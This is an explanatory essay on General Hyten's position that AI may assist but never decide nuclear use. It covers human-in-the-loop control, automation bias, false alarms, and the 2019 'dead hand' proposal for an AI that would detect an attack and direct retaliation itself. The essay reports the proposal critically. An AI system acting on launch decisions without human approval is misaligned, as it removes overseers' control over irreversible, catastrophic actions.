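An office that can't fund programs has to rely on knowing more than the people who can, so the size and skill of its staff matter. Hyten said in 2018 that a new mission needed additional people. When senators asked in 2025 whether the center had enough people with the right skills, Correll didn't answer yes or no, but said that it had recently "streamlined" its organization under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's workforce policy and that STRATCOM planned to look at the effects within two years.

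## What Hyten would and would not give to machines

Hyten made his two main public statements about artificial intelligence (AI) in NC3 in 2018, both in response to questions. In April, a Breaking Defense interviewer asked how AI would affect NC3 and nuclear operations. "I think AI can play an important part," Hyten said. After a brief pause, he added that anything nuclear needs "people in place at critical points" to keep "humans in the loop", because the work allows no mistakes and someone must check it.

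The other answer came in November, at the end of his Harvard talk. According to the transcript from U.S. Strategic Command, student Jackson Grigsby said he was scared that an adversary, or the United States, might develop an autonomous response to a perceived attack, and asked whether the government would ever adopt one. Hyten said AI could help in the nuclear mission, but "what it can never do is pull the trigger". He said a human had to decide how to respond based on everything "he or she sees, feels, understands", and a machine could never do that "even with full AI capabilities". He saw a significant role for AI in every element of military operations, for example in carrying out a campaign faster and more efficiently.

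Hyten told the students he had answered the same question in Canada the year before, while speaking with Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company. He called it one of his most intimidating moments as a speaker. This was probably at the Halifax forum in November 2017, since an attendee's account, Control Risks' *Over nukes and lobster a world takes shape*, places both men there. The conversation was not part of the nuclear panel where Hyten discussed illegal orders, because Schmidt was not on that panel.

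Schmidt also had a public session that Saturday, which Maclean's (2017) billed as the last of the day's one-on-ones. National Observer's *Tap young talent on looming security issues, Google executive urges* (2017) describes him taking questions from the crowd and does not mention Hyten. A small session called "AI: Awesome Initiative or Apocalypse Impending?" is a more likely match. The Halifax International Security Forum (2017) listed it on its draft agenda without naming speakers. That session was off the record, so if it is the right one, the Harvard answer may be the best public evidence of what Hyten said there.

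### What he settled

Hyten's phrase "in the loop" means that a system cannot act until a person approves. This is stricter than having a human "on the loop", where the system can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The difference matters most when the person does nothing. If an officer hesitates or loses her connection, the first system waits and the second goes ahead.

According to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, "on the loop" had become the Pentagon's standard term for AI and weapons by 2019, partly because some cyber defenses have to react faster than a person can. Hyten chose the stricter arrangement for nuclear systems, but he did not list the "critical points" where it would apply, and he was clearer about some NC3 tasks than others.

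| Task | What Hyten settled | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a warning | People must ask whether it is real | How much software may filter out before they see it |
| Relaying messages | He wanted a very large number of paths | Whether AI may choose among them |
| Preparing options | The STRATCOM commander presents them to the president | Whether software may draft or rank them |
| Deciding | Only the president decides | How far a machine's advice may shape the choice |
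| Releasing weapons | No machine may start a nuclear war | Which steps machines may carry out after a president's order |

The last row is less settled than "pull the trigger" suggests. Hyten used the phrase as a metaphor for deciding to go to war, and did not discuss the crews who would turn the keys. He insisted on having people at critical points, which suggests that he would have kept the crews. He also ended his Harvard answer by saying that AI should not be "the first to pull the trigger", which could imply that a machine might fire second. He probably misspoke, because the student had asked about retaliation and Hyten had just said that a human must decide on it.

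In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command proposed that AI pick the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. He said no human operator could do this with signals "going in 100 different directions" and an enemy listening to some of them.

Hyten's nearly infinite pathways would probably need something similar. Bad routing software could delay or lose an order, though authentication should stop it from forging one.

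### Why he wanted people at the sensors

In the April interview, Hyten said of a missile alert, "The first thing that goes through my mind is, is it valid?" He wanted to know whether the radars and satellites were working properly, and said this was why humans worked at the radars and missile operations centers. His next question was what the missile threatened. The head of Northern Command judged whether it endangered North America, and Hyten's staff judged whether it endangered U.S. or allied assets elsewhere.

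Software already does part of this work. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that warning systems use rule-based programs to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to people for validation. A newer system, Pathfinder, combines data from more than 300 sensors for the command that defends North American airspace. The person at the end of this process is supposed to ask Hyten's question.

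A calculation with invented figures shows why the question is worth asking even of very good software. Suppose the sensors see 1,000 harmless launches a year, and the software mistakes one in 10,000 of them for an attack. Suppose also that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and the software always catches it. Over those 1,000 years, the software would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one, so any given alarm would have about a 99 percent chance of being false, even though the software classified about 99.99 percent of launches correctly.

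An officer who knows only that the software is 99.99 percent accurate would draw the wrong conclusion. She needs information from outside the system. In the best-known example, which *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare 2020) recounts, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov received an electronic warning of an American missile attack in September 1983. He waited, then told his superiors he believed it was a computer error, and he was right. Petrov later explained that the system showed only five missiles, and he did not think anyone would start a nuclear war with so few.

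Klare's conclusion that machines are incapable of such doubts goes too far. A program can report that it is unsure, and an engineer could program it to follow Petrov's rule about small attacks. But someone would have to think of the rule in advance. Petrov could apply what he knew about war to a situation the system's designers had not foreseen.

### How advice can steer a decision

A program can shape a decision without making it. If it sorts several hundred intelligence reports and shows a duty officer the ten it rates most important, she can question only those ten. If another program reduces 40 possible responses to three and estimates the casualties from each, the president can choose only among those three, and there may be no time to examine the estimates.

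Human staffs also filter reports and leave options out, and Hyten depended on experts to prepare the choices he would present. But a president can ask a general why an option is missing, and the general has to answer for the omission. Modern machine-learning systems often cannot produce a reliable account of how they reached a result.

They would also have little relevant data to learn from. Warning software can learn from the many missile launches that sensors record every year. Software that ranks responses to a nuclear attack has no such record. Klare points out that there has been no nuclear war since the two bombs dropped on Japan. Designers would have to train the software on war games and simulations, which cannot show how real leaders would behave. This is a good reason to treat the third row of the table more cautiously than the first.

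People may also trust a machine too readily, a tendency that researchers call automation bias. Klare cites a 2018 study from RAND, a research organization, which predicted that commanders would probably rate an AI system's suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers. In February 2025, 30 specialists discussed the problem at a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). They noted considerable research in which people assume a machine's output is more reliable than a person's and follow its instructions even when they can see reasons not to.

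This evidence shows a general tendency, but it is a weaker guide to what a STRATCOM commander would do. The RAND passage is a forecast, and no one has watched a president use such a tool in a nuclear crisis. People can also have the opposite bias and ignore useful advice because it comes from a machine. The workshop's participants wanted more psychological research on how people react to the way a system presents options.

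Supporters of these tools reply that people make mistakes without them. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) gives an example from 1962. American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. During the crisis, U.S. leaders had planned to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing what the photographs implied. Software that linked them in time could have warned those leaders.

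Better software could also cut false alarms. In the example above, suppose a careful officer catches nine out of ten. Ten of the 100 false alarms would still get past her in 1,000 years. If new software made a tenth as many mistakes, only one would. But if she trusted the new software so much that she stopped checking, all ten of its false alarms would get past her, as many as before.

The officer would lose the whole gain only if she stopped checking completely, so a good tool may be worth having even if it makes people somewhat less careful. But the calculation is more favorable to software than a real conflict would be. An enemy who learned how to fool the program could cause the same mistake deliberately, and then the officer's checking would matter much more than the program's average accuracy.

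The other promised benefit is time. General Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM from December 2022, said in November 2024 that he wanted to bring a president options in a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours. The president could use the time saved to think. Some participants in the Federation's workshop feared that fast analysis could instead encourage leaders to decide faster. They also pointed out other ways to gain time. O'Brien suggests restoring the ability to refuel the president's aircraft in flight, which would keep it in the air longer.

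The *Aleksandrovsk* case is a good use for AI because analysts would have had days to check the connection against the photographs. They would not have that chance if a program interpreted a warning in the last few minutes before a launch decision. The workshop's speakers drew a similar distinction, which makes Hyten's rule that somebody has to check somewhat more specific by requiring enough time and information to do it.

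### The "dead hand" proposal

In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed going much further in *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine about security. According to Field (2019) in *Strangelove redux*, they believed that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI had left U.S. leaders too little time to respond to an attack. Air University's copy of their article, *America Needs a Dead Hand*, calls for considering "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". The system would detect an attack, choose from responses that leaders had approved beforehand, and direct the forces itself.

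Hyten said at Harvard that a human must judge that a response "is now required". Nobody can make that judgment months in advance, so his answer rules out the argument supporters could make that a human would still decide under this plan, only earlier.

The name "dead hand" comes from a Soviet system, usually called Perimeter. In Klare's account, if Perimeter detected a nuclear explosion and had lost contact with Moscow, it was to alert launch officers, who already had authority to retaliate and would have carried out the launch themselves. Lowther and McGiffin were therefore proposing a more automated system than the Soviet one their title referred to.

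Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea at a Georgetown University conference that September. He said the Defense Department had no stronger proponent of AI than him, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he paused. He had read the article claiming that America needed a dead hand, and his immediate answer was "No. We do not." His center was not involved in modernizing NC3 and was starting with safer projects, such as predicting helicopter engine breakdowns.

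Shanahan called a nuclear launch "the ultimate human decision", but he also cited the immaturity of the technology, a reason that weakens as AI improves. Hyten had ruled out the machine even if it had full capabilities, so better technology would not weaken his objection.

O'Brien disputed the claim about time. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile but slower over a long flight, so leaders would have more warning. Submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. He also doubted that a machine could cope with wartime information. A program that plays the board game Go always has the position of every piece, but in a war the enemy plants false data and destroys sensors. He concluded that AI should assist the person deciding.

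Hyten had faced a version of the same problem at Harvard, when another student asked about hypersonic weapons. He said he first needed to see the weapons, and asked for low-orbit satellites that could track them and show who had launched them. The satellites would give people better information and leave the decision to them.

Lowther (2019) replied in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that he and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title to draw readers to the subject. They succeeded, although most of the response was critical.

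### How much of NC3 could use AI

Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener of Technology for Global Security, a California think tank, thought the argument over launch authority was distracting people from a more likely development. In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (2019), they asked which parts of NC3 could use deep learning, a kind of machine learning that finds patterns in large amounts of data. They identified about 99 NC3 systems from public sources, interviewed experts in AI and NC3, and judged about 39 percent of the systems to be plausible candidates.

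Reiner and Wehsener then applied this 39 percent share to the whole of NC3 and wrote of "93-plus" systems. Estimates of NC3's size at the time ranged from 107 systems to 240, which would give about 42 to 94 candidates, so their figure fits only the high estimate. It also leaves out space systems, many of which they considered prime candidates.

The 99 systems are the ones that people outside the government can find out about, so they are not a random sample. If the true total is 107, this hardly matters, because only eight systems are missing from the study and the number of candidates must be between about 39 and 47. If the total is 240, 141 systems are missing and the number of candidates could be anywhere from 39 to 180.

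Although deep learning is "plausible" in these systems, none of the designers interviewed said they intended to add it. Many of the candidate systems, including equipment in submarine radio rooms, process signals or carry voice and data. They mostly relay messages, a task on which Hyten's rule gives little guidance.

Reiner and Wehsener worried that errors would add up when one such system feeds another. If each of ten systems in a row is right 99 percent of the time, and nobody catches the mistakes, the final result will be wrong in almost one case in ten. They also asked what would happen to "dual phenomenology", the practice of confirming an attack with two different kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radar. If similar software interpreted the data from both, one flaw could make a false attack appear on each.

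### What later commanders and Congress added

Cotton kept Hyten's rule that machines must not make the decision, but he described more of the work AI might do beforehand. In October 2024, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, he said that AI "will enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions. He also called for research into how errors could spread from one AI model to another. Some people took him to mean that AI would decide on nuclear war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024), he answered the following month that STRATCOM would never have a WOPR, the computer that controls U.S. nuclear weapons in the film *WarGames*. He wanted AI to help sort intelligence and track the state of his forces.

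STRATCOM's 2025 written statement to Congress, which Mishra and Reiner quote, is broader than Hyten's Harvard answer. In it, STRATCOM promises to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on starting or ending nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warnings and advice. But STRATCOM does not specify which actions are critical, a gap Hyten had also left in 2018.

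Days before Cotton's *WarGames* remark, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Peru and agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The non-binding agreement covers a point on which Hyten, Shanahan and Cotton already agreed. It does not restrict the use of AI in warning systems or in preparing options.

Congress addressed more of the process in the defense act for fiscal year 2025. Section 1638, which the Federation's report quotes, makes it U.S. policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These include checks that a message really comes from the command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. The law therefore covers the release of weapons, where Hyten had been vague, but it is too general for an engineer to determine whether a program may rank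 options for a president. In June 2025 the Federation reported that the government had no known agreed guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to NC3.

By then Shanahan had retired, and his focus had shifted from the question he answered in 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) regards automated launch as a danger that governments understand and can prohibit fairly easily. He is more concerned about AI outside NC3, in ordinary intelligence work and conventional weapons. An analyst might use a language model to summarize reports on troop movements, and another office might include the summary in an assessment that reaches the president. Everyone in the nuclear chain could follow the rules without knowing that AI had shaped what they read.

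After becoming vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Hyten said that NC3 was "intertwined" with Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon project to collect data from many sensors and send it quickly to all the forces in an operation. He said some parts of NC3 would have to stay separate because of "the unique nature of the nuclear business", but that NC3 would operate in significant elements of the larger system. Klare takes this to mean that automated conventional systems will feed the nuclear one, or serve as its model. Hyten did not go that far in the remarks Klare quotes, but the overlap he described makes it hard to confine a rule about AI to NC3.

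Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure of any use of generative AI, which produces text or images, in assessments that support nuclear options. Language models have become much more capable since he wrote, so they are more useful to analysts and probably easier to trust. With disclosure, a commander would at least know which conclusions to question. The requirement would be hard to enforce, because an analyst may not know how an earlier office produced the summary on her desk.
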